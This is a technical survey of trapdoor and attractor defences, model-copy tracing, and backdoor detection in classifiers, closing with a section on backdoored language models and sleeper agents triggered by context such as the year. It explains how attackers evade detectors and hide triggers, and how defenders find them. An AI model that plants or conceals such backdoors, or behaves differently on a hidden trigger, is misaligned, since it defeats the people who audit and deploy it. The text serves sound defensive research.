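DARCY is a trapdoor defence for text classifiers against attacks that use a fixed phrase to mislead the classifier on almost any text, so the attacker's change is global here too. Its designers tried an attack that reconstructs information about the trapdoors and uses it to build a stand-in for the detector. According to *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024), that attack failed when DARCY used its normal number of trapdoors. The paper presents its own attack, which gets past the defence.

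Liu and Chen (2024), in *Trap-MID*, use trapdoors to protect privacy. In a model inversion attack, someone who has a face recogniser tries to reconstruct what a person in its training data looks like. She searches for realistic faces that the model confidently assigns to that person. Liu and Chen give each person y a trigger k and train the model to recognise y in any image that contains it:

x′ = (1 − α) x + α k

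The search should then settle on some other face with the trigger blended in, and miss the private one. The 2020 trapdoors did not work for this purpose because inversion attacks search for natural images, and a conspicuous pattern makes an image look unnatural. Liu and Chen therefore train the triggers to be hard to notice. They prove a lower bound on how probable triggered images are under the model, relative to private ones. The bound rises as the trigger becomes more effective and more natural, but they state that they cannot guarantee an attack will be misled.

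The trigger is the same for every image of a given person, so averaging might expose it. An attacker could run the inversion many times from different starting points and average the reconstructed faces. If the trap caught most of the runs, the result would be close to an average face plus a faint copy of k. Unlike Carlini's estimate, this would be a pixel pattern, and she would learn from it that the reconstructions are decoys. This is extrapolated from how the defence works, and Liu and Chen do not report such a test.

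Other recent traps concern model theft, where an attacker trains a copy of a model on the model's answers. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes HoneypotNet, a 2025 defence that plants a backdoor that activates only in the stolen copy, so the owner can later recognise the copy. The thief has full access to the copy and could attack it as often as she likes. If these attacks tend to find the backdoor, they would give her samples. The defence in *Let Them Steal* aims to divert the thief while she is still querying a language model.

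*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses a trap against hostile backdoors in training data. During training, it adds a parallel branch to the network as a honeypot, which absorbs the association between trigger and class. The owner removes the branch before using the model, so the finished model doesn't contain the trap and an attacker has nothing to average.

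### A fixed trigger inside the deployed model

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, do the opposite and keep a constant pattern in the model permanently. They train a classifier f to guess at random on an ordinary image x and to answer correctly on x + τ, where τ is the same for all images. The deployed model adds the trigger itself:

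f_t(x) = f(x + τ)

Users notice nothing unusual. The defence aims to resist adversarial examples that an attacker computes on another model in the hope that they will also fool the defended one. In the simpler of two versions, each value of τ is either +ε_t or −ε_t, chosen at random, like the pattern of an additive watermark.

The theory behind the defence suggests what an attacker might average. A classifier that guesses among C classes has an average loss of log C, and one that answers correctly has a loss near zero. Adding τ must therefore lower the average loss by about log C. If the loss changes linearly between x and x + τ, the average gradient multiplied by τ equals −log C. From this Yu and colleagues conclude that

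τ = −ε_t · sign(E[∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)])

If that is right, someone who can obtain gradients for many labelled images can average them to find the sign of the trigger at each pixel. The parts that depend on the particular image cancel, and the common slope remains.

The argument does not fully support the conclusion. The equation for log C fixes only a sum over all pixels, so the average gradient could have the wrong sign at some of them. Yu and colleagues also say that the linear approximation becomes harder to maintain as the trigger grows.

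An attacker who recovers the trigger τ can subtract it from an image, which cancels the pattern that the model adds and leaves f(x), a random guess. If she can change each pixel by at most ε, then by the second theorem she can increase the average loss by at most (ε/ε_t) log C, which she achieves by subtracting a scaled-down copy of τ. With ten classes and an ε of 8 grey levels, the increase is about 0.29 when the trigger size ε_t is 64. When ε_t is 8, the increase is 2.3 and the model is back to guessing.

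An attacker who has the deployed model's files may not need to average, because τ is a constant stored in them. Averaging would matter more to an attacker who can only send images and see the scores. She would have to estimate gradients from small changes in the scores, which takes many queries and adds noise, but averaging over images would reduce that noise too.

Yu and colleagues tested neither case. Their attackers compute adversarial examples on a surrogate model and transfer them. With a fixed trigger of 16 grey levels, the defended CIFAR-10 classifiers classified an average of 72% of these images correctly across four attacks, compared with 14% for undefended ones. When the attacker trained her surrogate with the same method, the defended classifiers' accuracy fell to 65%. Her surrogate has its own random trigger, so averaging its gradients would reveal nothing about the defender's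 trigger.

That may not hold for the second version, in which the trigger is learned. After each round of training, the method adds up gradients over the whole training set and moves τ against the sign of the sum, so the trigger itself comes from averaging. Two people who train on similar data might arrive at similar triggers. In this version, accuracy under the same four attacks fell from about 83% to 62% when the surrogate used the defender's method, a much larger drop than with a random trigger. Similar triggers are one possible explanation for the difference.

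An attacker who averaged gradients would need a fairly accurate result. Yu and colleagues used −τ as an attack and reversed a random share of its signs. The attack quickly stopped working as they reversed more of them. If the loss were linear, the attack would have kept 80% of its effect after one sign in ten was reversed.

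## Attractors: many local traps in place of one global one

A trapdoor gives almost every input the same shortcut to a wrong answer, so the adversarial examples it catches share a pattern that an attacker can estimate by averaging them. In 2020, Zhang, Chang and Lee proposed an alternative that scatters many traps over the input space and defines each trap by the direction of the gradients around it.

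### What counts as an attractor

An attack moves an image x along the gradient of some objective function L, such as the classifier's loss for a class t. Zhang and colleagues call a point x₀ a μ-attractor if it has a neighbourhood, its basin, in which every x satisfies

cos(∇ₓ L(x, t), x₀ − x) ≥ 1 − μ

The cosine compares the gradient at x with the direction from x to x₀. The gradient points straight at the attractor if μ is 0 and may be off by up to 37 degrees if μ is 0.2. Some attacks climb the gradient and others descend it, depending on whether they lower the score of the correct class or raise the score of another. A defended model therefore needs attractors for both L and −L.

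The definition of a trapdoor sets no such condition on the gradient at x.

### Adding a watermark decoder to a classifier

A watermark decoder that knows n messages can give an image n scores, one for how well it matches each message. Because watermarks are faint, every image has a marked version close by, and the score for a message rises as the image moves toward that version. The marked versions therefore act as attractors. Zhang and colleagues take a decoder W with as many messages as the classifier C has classes, and publish the sum of the two, scaled to a fixed total:

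M(x) = (C(x) + W(x)) / |C(x) + W(x)|

Each class is tied to a message, so an attacker who pushes up the score of class 7 also pushes up the match with message 7. The detector uses only W(x) and raises an alarm if any message matches unusually well or unusually badly, or if the scores vary too much. After an untargeted attack, which only moves the input away from the correct class, the message with the worst match probably belongs to that class, so the owner can often restore the right answer.

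For this to work, the decoder must have little influence on the answers but a large influence on the gradients. Zhang and colleagues checked both on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a QIM decoder. The classifier had much larger outputs than the decoder but much smaller gradients. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.9% on MNIST and from 90.1% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10.

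They also found the nearest attractor for each digit and compared its direction with the gradient. The cosine was above 0.8, clearly separated from the values for the undefended classifier. A perfect QIM decoder would reach only about 0.87 if the pixels' distances from their grid points were evenly spread, because it pulls every pixel with the same force regardless of distance.

The pull is weaker for attackers who see only the model's final answer. For them, the relevant function is the share of nearby points that the model assigns to class t, and just over half of the digits had a cosine of at least 0.1 with the direction of the nearest attractor. That still seems to be enough for detection. Sign-OPT, which uses only final answers, was allowed up to 40,000 queries per image, and the detector caught 99.6% of its adversarial examples on MNIST and 94.7% on CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate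 of 0.5%.

All these tests assume that the attacker can't detach the decoder. Someone who has the model's files can detach it, which leaves the undefended classifier and exposes the messages without any averaging. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues trained a single network with two alternative last layers, one for classes and one for messages, and then added the two layers together. They did this only for a spread-spectrum decoder and suspected that someone might find a way around it.

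### A trapdoor that attacks would miss

The counterexample to trapdoors uses similar parts. C is again an ordinary classifier, D estimates the probability that an image contains a trapdoor, and W now reports which class's trapdoor it is. The combined model is

M(x) = D(x) · W(x) + (1 − D(x)) · C(x)

On a clean image D is close to 0, so the model answers as C does. On an image with a trapdoor D is close to 1, and the model gives the class that the trapdoor stands for. The model therefore does everything that trapdoor training asks of it. Its gradient, by the product rule, is

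∇M = D ∇W + (1 − D) ∇C + (W − C) ∇D

Near a clean image, the first term almost vanishes and the second is almost ∇C, the gradient of the undefended classifier. The last term could still point toward the trapdoor if D rose steeply, so D must be both small and flat around clean images. Zhang and colleagues built such a model for MNIST, with an additive watermark as the trapdoor, and found that the part from C dominated the gradients on the 10,000 test images. An attack that follows these gradients would find one of the classifier's natural weaknesses, which the detector would not recognise.

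This proves that a model can reach the training goal without having a working trap, but it doesn't show that training produces such models. Zhang and colleagues assembled theirs by hand from three parts. The high detection rates that Shan and colleagues measured are better evidence of how trained networks behave.

The only structural difference from the attractor model is the weighting. Letting the decoder's influence grow with the strength of the watermark it finds would leave clean images unaffected, but it would also disable the trap on those images, which is where attacks start.

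### What an average of gradients would reveal

Zhang and colleagues did not try to recover the messages by averaging. We can predict the result from the formulas for their two decoders, but the following derivation is not theirs, and nobody appears to have tested it.

The spread-spectrum decoder measures the squared distance between the image and a message m, pixel by pixel, and converts a small distance into a high score. If all pixels have equal weight, the gradient of the score is

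g(x) = k (m − x)

where k is positive and varies somewhat with the distance. Suppose pixels run from 0 to 1 and each message bit is 0 or 1. Where the bit is 1, the gradient is never negative, whatever the image. Where it is 0, the gradient is never positive. Averaged over images with a mean brightness of 0.5, it comes to about +0.5k or −0.5k, which reveals the bit.

The classifier also adds a gradient, but averaging mostly cancels it, apart from any weakness that nearly all images share. This leaves the attacker with the message for each class. The attractors of this decoder therefore do have a global pattern, and averaging gradients should expose it much as averaging images exposes w.

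With QIM, the direction of the pull depends on the pixel's value. On the grid used earlier, embedding a 1 pulls a pixel of 150 down toward 96 and a pixel of 170 up toward 224. For values spread evenly between 96 and 224, half the pulls go each way, so they average to zero. The same holds for embedding a 0, so the plain average contains no trace of the message.

But the attacker knows her own images. If she also knows the grid, she can tell that a 1 pulls a pixel of 150 down and a 0 pulls it up, toward 160. She can then reverse the sign of every gradient where a 1 would pull down and average the results, which restores the message.

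Even the plain average cancels only when the grid is fine. Zhang and colleagues used two step sizes, 3 and 128, on pixels that range from 0 to 255. With a step of 128, bit 0 has a point at 64 and bit 1 has one at 192, and the next points, 320 and 448, are out of range. Each bit therefore pulls toward a single fixed value, much as in spread spectrum. If pixel values are evenly spread, a 1 pulls up three quarters of the time and a 0 pulls down three quarters of the time, so the average gradient keeps half its strength and its sign gives the bit. An attacker who can choose her inputs may not need to average. In a uniform grey image with a value of 128, every pixel that uses the coarse step lies between the two points, so if the decoder dominates the gradient, the gradient from that one image reveals all the coarse bits.

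### Attacks that average

Zhang and colleagues included the coarse step because some attacks already average gradients. To build a universal adversarial perturbation, for example, an attacker combines what works on many images. Fine traps that pull different images in different directions tend to cancel out when averaged, so the coarse step adds traps with a broader slope and gives them more weight. This creates a trade-off that the paper does not discuss, because the traps that survive averaging are also the ones whose messages the average can reveal.

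Universal perturbations are a useful test of the defence for the same reason. Against the QIM version on CIFAR-10, they fooled the classifier on 87.0% of images, only slightly fewer than the 93.1% without a defence. The detector caught most of these, so only 4.9% of attacks succeeded unnoticed. When the attacks could also use the answers that the owner's system had corrected, the rate of unnoticed success for universal perturbations rose to 28.1%, the highest of all 18 attacks on that dataset. On MNIST it was 14.1%, while adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples, limited the same attack's success rate to 1.5%.

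Against the obfuscated spread-spectrum version, universal perturbations fooled the classifier on 89.7% of the CIFAR-10 images, but the detector caught 99.9% of those. This fits the derivation. If the common part of the gradients is the message, a perturbation built from it changes the match with the message on every image, which is what the detector looks for. An attacker who wanted to evade the detector would instead use the same average to learn which direction to avoid, as Carlini did with the trapdoor signature.

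Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks to get past attractors by smoothing the gradient. The attacks are variants of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps from a random point near the original image. One variant averages the gradient over successive steps, another over random points near the current image, and a third does both. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded undetected at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

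| What the attack averages over | QIM, MNIST | QIM, CIFAR-10 | Spread spectrum, MNIST | Spread spectrum, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive steps | 17.6% | 22.5% | 36.6% | 44.3% |
| Nearby points | 6.3% | 6.9% | 38.3% | 46.0% |
| Both | 20.7% | 24.3% | 39.2% | 46.2% |

Ordinary PGD had succeeded undetected against the QIM version in at most 0.1% of cases, so smoothing helps considerably. But part of the increase may have come from the new attacks also restarting until they found an adversarial example and being able to change each pixel by a different amount.

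The table can't confirm that spread spectrum is more open to averaging. Only the spread-spectrum model was obfuscated, so the two columns differ in more than the decoder. The attacks also averaged over steps and neighbouring points for a single image, which helps an attacker get past small traps but doesn't estimate a secret that many images share.

The result is somewhat at odds with the formula for spread spectrum. The gradient k(m − x) hardly changes between neighbouring points, so smoothing should leave it unchanged and the attack should still move toward the message. But many attacks escaped, which suggests that the obfuscated network had learned the messages only roughly, with gradients less regular than the formula implies. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the QIM version's mixture of fine and coarse traps, which may also be right.

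### A different set of attractors for each buyer

Researchers later used attractors for another purpose, in which averaging plays the opposite role. A company may sell the same classifier to many customers, for instance in cars. A malicious buyer can experiment on her own car until she finds a change to a road sign that fools the classifier, then make the same change to a real sign. That sign will fool every passing car that runs the same model.

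*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines one classifier with a different decoder for each buyer. The messages come from a secret seed, so a new copy needs 2 kilobytes of storage and no training. When a separate classifier was trained for each buyer, each copy took about 3,800 seconds to train and 78 megabytes to store.

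The table shows how often an adversarial example that fools one copy also fools another when the attack is Hop Skip Jump, which needs only the model's final answers.

| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| Spread-spectrum attractors | 47.7% | 27.5% |
| QIM attractors | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The spread-spectrum decoder in these copies is even simpler than the one from 2020. It correlates the image with the message, so the gradient of its score is a multiple of m for every image, which makes the pattern completely global. Zhang and colleagues found that this decoder has almost no effect on some images, whose gradients are nearly identical in two copies, and they recommend the QIM version for practical use.

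Several buyers can pool their copies. In the collusion attack that Zhang and colleagues designed, the colluders average the outputs of their K copies, which for a shared classifier C and decoders R₁ to R_K gives

C(x) + (R₁(x) + … + R_K(x))/K

apart from the scaling. They run DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point at which the answer changes, on this average. They keep only the examples that fool every one of their own copies and try those on the victim. As when film customers average their marked copies, what the copies share (here the classifier) stays, and the attractors cancel.

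If the decoders' gradients point in unrelated directions, averaging K copies shrinks them only by a factor of the square root of K. If one decoder's gradient is ten times as large as the classifier's, colluders would have to average 100 copies to make the two equal. In the experiments, which used QIM attractors on separately trained classifiers, the attack's success rate rose gradually and roughly in proportion to the number of copies. The colluders in these experiments could see each model's parameters, which gave them an advantage over the buyers in this scenario, who see only final answers.

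### Attractors with a changing weight

Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, looked at what the colluders' examples exploit. In 10,000 attacks on CIFAR-10 images, the change in the model's score came almost entirely from either the attractors or the original classifier, and seldom equally from both. The attractors' share was slightly smaller with eight copies than with one. A simple simulation reproduced the rise in success with more copies. Every simulated copy had the same weak regions, inherited from the original classifier, plus others created by its own attractors. The more copies a point fools, the more likely it is to lie in a shared weak region, where it also fools the victim.

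Their remedy is to change the weight of the attractors from input to input. The copy for buyer i computes, before scaling,

C(x) + α(x) · Rᵢ(x)

where α depends on the gap between the classifier's two highest scores. The weight is large if the gap is small, because attacks on such images are the most likely to exploit the original classifier. It is close to zero for medium gaps and large again for wide ones, where the attractors can be strong without changing the answer. A plot of the weight against the gap is shaped like a U. As an attack proceeds, the gap changes and the attractors change with it, so the search may go round in circles.

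Under the DeepFool collusion attack, the success rate levelled off at about 15% with up to forty copies, whereas with a fixed weight it kept growing linearly. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 95.1%, compared with 94.5% with a fixed weight. Zhang and colleagues also tried a collusion version of the boundary attack, which moves an input along the border between two classes while keeping it misclassified by every colluder's copy. Its success rate grew much more slowly than with a fixed weight. But the attack could handle only ten copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on traffic signs, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the rate would level off or keep climbing.

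The 15% may not be a real ceiling. The attractors of many copies favour no particular class, so the average of enough copies should still rank the classes as the original classifier does, whatever the weight. The design also keeps the attractors from overturning any answer the original gives by a wide margin, so an image that the original gets confidently wrong will fool nearly every copy, including the victim's. Both collusion attacks stop near the border between classes, where the attractors are strong. Colluders who used the average to push further past the border might do better, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such an attack.

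The new weighting also made it harder for attackers to attack their own copy. HopSkipJump succeeded on 44.3% of CIFAR-10 images, down from 97.5%. This suggests that part of the protection comes from making the attack's search fail, and attacks that search differently have often broken such defences.

### Tracing an attack or a leak to its copy

A seller who can't prevent an attack may still be able to find out whose copy it came from. In *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues attach to each copy a small network called a tracer, trained so that slight noise greatly changes its output. An attack on the copy then tends to change the tracer's output more than the classifier's. The tracers are all the same network, but each has its outputs in a different order. Given an adversarial example, the seller runs every tracer on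 it and picks the one that scores the wrong class highest relative to the right one.

With five copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier, this method identified the source of 98.0% of boundary attacks. It often worked even when an example also fooled other copies. But when the attacker required her example to fool two copies at once, the accuracy fell to 50.0%, because the two tracers pull the attack in different directions and it concentrates on the classifier they share. Fang and colleagues restored the accuracy to 97.5% by giving each copy a slightly different classifier as well. This removes the shared classifier that the colluders had exploited, but it requires training a classifier for every buyer.

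Recent work studies the same problem in leaked models, mostly in federated learning, where several data owners train a model together and each holds a copy. Colluders can average the parameters of their copies. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) planted secret trigger inputs in each copy as a fingerprint. With ordinary training, the copies learned their triggers perfectly, but the fingerprints depended on internal features that did not survive averaging with even one other copy. *BlackCATT* (2026) averages random groups of copies during training and rewards fingerprints that survive. The scheme also held up fairly well when colluders built a model from randomly chosen layers of their copies instead of averaging them.

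How many colluders such marks can withstand depends on the task. *ZK-Trace* (2026) marks models that monitor interference with satellite navigation. It reports that one version of its scheme traced every coalition of two or three copies in its tests. With five colluders, that version traced 70% of the coalitions on the navigation data and 20% on CIFAR-10, without accusing an innocent participant in either case.

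## Backdoors whose trigger changes with the input

A defender who downloads a trained classifier has no triggered images to average, but she can still check the classifier for a hostile backdoor. If one trigger works on every input, she can search for it with just the model and some ordinary labelled images.

### Searching for one pattern that fits every image

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), turned this search into a tool. For each class t, it looks for a pattern p and a mask m that minimise

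average over x of ℓ(t, f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p)) + λ |m|

Here f is the classifier, ℓ is the loss, and the mask can take any value between 0 and 1. The first term is small if f assigns the patched images to class t. The second term, the sum of the mask's values, keeps the patch small. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that f assigns more than 99% of the patched images to class t.

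A large enough patch can make the classifier output any class. For example, a picture of a cat that covers the whole image will make it output "cat". A much smaller patch should be enough for a backdoored class. The tool therefore compares the patch sizes of all classes and calculates an anomaly index, which is a patch's distance from the median size divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. If the median patch covers 100 pixels and the median distance is 10, a patch of 16 pixels has an index of 5.7. The tool flags small patches with an index above 2.

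The index was above 3 for all six backdoored classifiers tested and below 2 for their clean counterparts. The tool identified the right class each time, but in a face recogniser with 1,283 people it also wrongly flagged 23 other classes.

The search is a form of averaging, because each step changes the pattern in proportion to the mask multiplied by the average gradient over all the images. The gradients add up at a position where every image needs a brighter pixel, but they cancel and leave the pattern unchanged there if half the images need a brighter pixel and half a darker one.

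The search may find a pattern other than the attacker's. In four of the classifiers the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, and the search found a similar, slightly smaller patch in the same place. The attack on the other two designs its trigger to activate particular neurons. For these classifiers, the search found patches in other parts of the image, about 11 and 6 times smaller than the originals, but they activated the same neurons. In one of the two models, the average activation of the neurons most involved in the backdoor was 2.1 on clean images, 8.1 with the reconstructed patch and 17.1 with the original trigger.

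*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) shows that outsiders can exploit this too, by constructing several working triggers without the original trigger or the training data. A person crops parts or picks colours from adversarial examples computed on a smoothed version of the classifier. The paper concludes that such a backdoor is not secret, because anyone with access to the classifier can use it.

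### Triggers that fit only one image

An attacker can make the search less effective by using a trigger that works on fewer images. In their survey of backdoors, Li and colleagues describe partial backdoors, which respond to the trigger only on images from one class. Averaging over images from all classes then mixes a few useful gradients with many useless ones. The survey also describes an attack that draws the trigger and its position at random from a fixed set. The choice doesn't depend on the image, so every trigger in the set still works on any image, and in principle the search has many correct answers.

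Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, tied the trigger to the image. Their attacker controls the whole training process and trains two networks together, the classifier f and a generator g that takes an image and returns a trigger for it. Each training image receives one of three treatments:

- With probability 0.1, it gets its own trigger, and the attacker labels it with the target class.
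- With probability 0.1, it gets a trigger made for a different image, and it keeps its true label.
- Otherwise it stays clean and keeps its true label.

The second treatment trains the classifier to ignore a trigger placed on any image other than the one it was generated for. A further loss term, |x − x′| / |g(x) − g(x′)|, is large when two different images receive similar triggers, so minimizing it leads the generator to produce more varied triggers.

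The cross-trigger test checks whether this has worked by putting one image's trigger on another. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on their own attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*. Nguyen and Tran report the share of images that the classifier still gets right, whereas Li, Li and colleagues report the share on which the attack succeeds.

| Attack and data | Success with the image's own trigger | With another image's trigger |
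|---|---|---|
| Input-aware, MNIST | 99.5% | 95.3% classified correctly |
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 88.2% classified correctly |
| Input-aware, traffic signs | 99.8% | 96.8% classified correctly |
| Sample-specific, ImageNet | 99.5% | attack succeeds on 23.3% |
| Sample-specific, faces | 100% | attack succeeds on 98.1% |

Neural Cleanse did not detect the input-aware backdoor on any of the three datasets. Nguyen and Tran then repeated the CIFAR-10 attack without training the classifier to reject triggers made for other images, but kept the loss term that rewards varied triggers. Almost any trigger now worked on any image, with a cross-trigger accuracy of about 10%, and Neural Cleanse easily detected the backdoor, with an anomaly index of 9.43. Varied triggers therefore hid the backdoor only when the classifier also rejected triggers made for other images.

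The attack by Li, Li and colleagues requires less control, because the attacker only contributes poisoned images to someone else's training set. A neural network of the kind used for watermarking hides a short string, such as the name of the target class, in each of these images as faint noise. The noise depends on the image, but the string is always the same. The trigger is therefore a form of informed embedding, and the classifier in effect becomes its decoder. Poisoning 2% of the training images was enough for a success rate above 95%.

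Their definition requires different images to have different triggers, but it allows a trigger to work on the wrong image, and on faces it usually did. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that this is because faces resemble one another (they had also aligned and cropped them all in the same way). A single noise pattern works on 98.1% of the faces, which makes it practically a global perturbation on that dataset. Dependence on the image can therefore hardly explain why Neural Cleanse reconstructed only a meaningless pattern, with a lower index than for two attacks with a fixed trigger. A likelier reason is that Neural Cleanse searches for small patches, while the noise covers the whole picture.

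### Different pixels, one answer

However much the triggers vary, the classifier must assign all the triggered images to the same class, which limits how well the attacker can hide what those images have in common.

Many classifiers end in a linear layer that turns an activation vector a into a score w_c · a + b_c for each class c. Take an image of class c that the model classifies correctly, and let d be the change that its trigger causes in a. Before the change, class c has a higher score than the target class t, and afterwards class t has the higher score. So for every such image

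(w_t − w_c) · d > 0

An average of positive numbers is positive, so the average of d over many images can't be zero. If class t typically trails class c by 5 points on clean images and leads by 3 on triggered ones, the average change contributes 8 points in favour of t. The changes to the pixels have no such constraint and can average to zero.

But this common direction doesn't necessarily reveal the backdoor. Ordinary images of class t also differ from those of class c in the direction w_t − w_c, because that is how the classifier tells them apart. To detect a backdoor, the defender needs to find activity that triggered images share but genuine images of class t lack. She also needs triggered images or a way to produce them, and backdoors with cryptographic guarantees are designed to keep both from her.

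Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, argue that such activity exists. A trigger works whatever else is in the picture, so the neurons that respond to it should take similar values on all triggered images. The activations of these images should therefore lie close to a hyperplane, a flat surface on which some coordinates are fixed while the others vary. Plots for six kinds of backdoor, including the input-aware one, showed this pattern for most triggered images but not for clean ones.

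The argument seems to apply even to a trigger that works on only one image. The network has to check whether the trigger matches the image, but every successful attack passes that check, and later layers can represent this result the same way each time.

Their tool, FeatureRE, searches for the hyperplane and for the triggers at once. It splits the classifier at the last convolutional layer into a first part A, which computes activations, and a second part B, which computes the answer from them. A separate network F learns to alter each image in its own way. The tool then computes

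t = average over x of m ⊙ A(F(x))

where m now selects neurons instead of pixels and t is the pattern of activations they share, not a class. The search looks for an F and an m for which writing t into the activations of clean images makes B answer with the suspected class. Three limits keep the result plausible. F may change the images only slightly, the selected neurons must have similar values on all altered images, and m may cover only about 5% of the activations. FeatureRE tries every pair of source and target class and reports a backdoor if the success rate exceeds 80%.

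The defender averages activations, as Carlini did to estimate the trapdoor signature, but she has to generate the images herself. Ten clean images per class were enough.

Wang, Mei and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers with the input-aware backdoor and 20 clean ones. FeatureRE labelled 95% of the 40 correctly. Four earlier reconstruction tools, which all look for a fixed pattern in the pixels, labelled between 50% and 58% correctly, where guessing would get 50%. On ImageNet with sample-specific triggers, FeatureRE detected four of five backdoored models and flagged none of the five clean ones. Reversing the sign of the selected neurons cut the input-aware backdoor's success rate from 92.4% to 0.4% and barely changed accuracy on clean images.

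When Wang, Mei and colleagues split the network at the 13th layer, accuracy had already reached 98% with a fixed trigger but was 85% with input-aware triggers. With input-aware triggers, it rose to 95% only when they split the network at the last convolutional layer. They tested only 40 models per attack, so a few models could shift these percentages noticeably, but the later rise is what one would expect if the network needs more layers to match a trigger to an image.

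Wang, Mei and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the backdoor so that its activations depend on the rest of the image. FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%. This training also reduced the model's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%, and the backdoor's success rate from almost 100% to 93.7%. They take these losses as support for their view that a successful backdoor must leave a separate trace in the last convolutional layer. But a backdoor that works 94% of the time is still successful, and a user with nothing to compare the model to might accept its accuracy.

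### Finding the poisoned images in a training set

A defender who trains her own classifier on data from elsewhere is better off, because the triggered images are in her possession. She just doesn't know which ones they are. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, separate them in five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. For each class, compute the activation vectors of all images with that label and subtract their average.
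3. Find the direction v in which the remaining vectors vary most.
4. Score each image by the square of its component along v, and remove those with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender considers possible.
5. Train a new classifier on what is left.

This works if the poisoned images have a different average from the clean ones. Suppose that a share ε of the images in a class are poisoned and that the gap between the two averages has length D. The gap adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance in its own direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate almost all the poisoned images from the clean ones if

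D² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. If one image in eleven is poisoned, D must be at least 8.1σ. The extra variance is then about 5.5σ², so the gap stands out clearly. As with spread-spectrum watermarks whose messages are unknown, the defender finds a secret direction through the variance because she can't sort the samples before averaging.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with small fixed triggers, some of them a single coloured pixel. They added 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. Before the clean-up, the triggers worked on 90% to 100% of test images. In the attacks in the main text, the clean-up left at most 7 of the 500 poisoned images, and the success rate fell close to that of the same trigger on a classifier trained on clean data.

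The same calculation on raw pixels failed, even when the trigger was in the same place in every image, because a single pixel is small compared with the differences between photographs. But that pixel predicts the label so reliably that training amplifies it, and the activations show a clear gap. Averaging in feature space can therefore help even when the pixel trigger doesn't change with the input.

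An attacker can defeat the method by making the activations of poisoned images close to those of the target class, as in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019). In that paper's experiments, the defender had the advantage of knowing which class to examine. That class contained 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the method flagged 135. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it flagged almost half of the 100. The inequality for the linear layer doesn't help here, because training pushes both clean and poisoned images to the same side of the boundary.

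The sample-specific trigger also caused problems for spectral signatures. When Li, Li and colleagues used the method to score 50 clean and 50 poisoned images, the clean ones received unexpectedly high scores. In a different experiment, FeatureRE detected most classifiers backdoored with this trigger. The two results are compatible because a backdoor can use many directions in feature space, not necessarily the one with the highest variance.

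Poisoning fewer images also helps the attacker. If only 1% of a class is poisoned, the theorem requires a gap of about 24σ, although the method may still work with a smaller gap. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines the method for models that process program code, where attacks had a 100% success rate at a poisoning rate of 1%.

### Triggers in language models

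*Lethe* (2025) describes how a trigger in text can be a fixed phrase, a topic, a sentence structure or a style. An attacker who rewrites every prompt in a certain style changes different words each time, much as an input-aware generator changes different pixels in each image. Some triggers are ordinary details of the context. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of sleeper agents, models that behave well until a detail such as the current year in the system prompt sets off harmful behaviour.

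According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner gets a model to reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorised, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these as candidate triggers. Like Neural Cleanse, it depends on a pattern that stays the same from sample to sample. It reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models whose hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, but it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

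*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, with no fixed wording. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, which is too few to average. That text was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

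Other methods average activations. The basic calculation is the difference between two means

d = μ(triggered) − μ(clean)

usually scaled to length 1. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) estimates this direction from 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger, and then edits the model's weights to remove it. One of its test cases shows what else an average can pick up. The backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests, so the triggered responses were refusals and the ordinary ones were not. The resulting direction overlapped strongly (0.73) with the directions that a Qwen model uses for refusals in general, and removing it could have damaged legitimate refusals as well. The remedy was to generate one response to the clean prompt and measure the activations on that same response after both versions of the prompt. The refusal then no longer differs between the two groups, and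 the trigger does.

A defender can only do this if she already has the trigger. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same difference of averages for image models and says this is why it isn't meant as a defence. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) averages the difference between a backdoored model and its clean original on the same prompts. This requires a clean copy of the model as well as triggered prompts.

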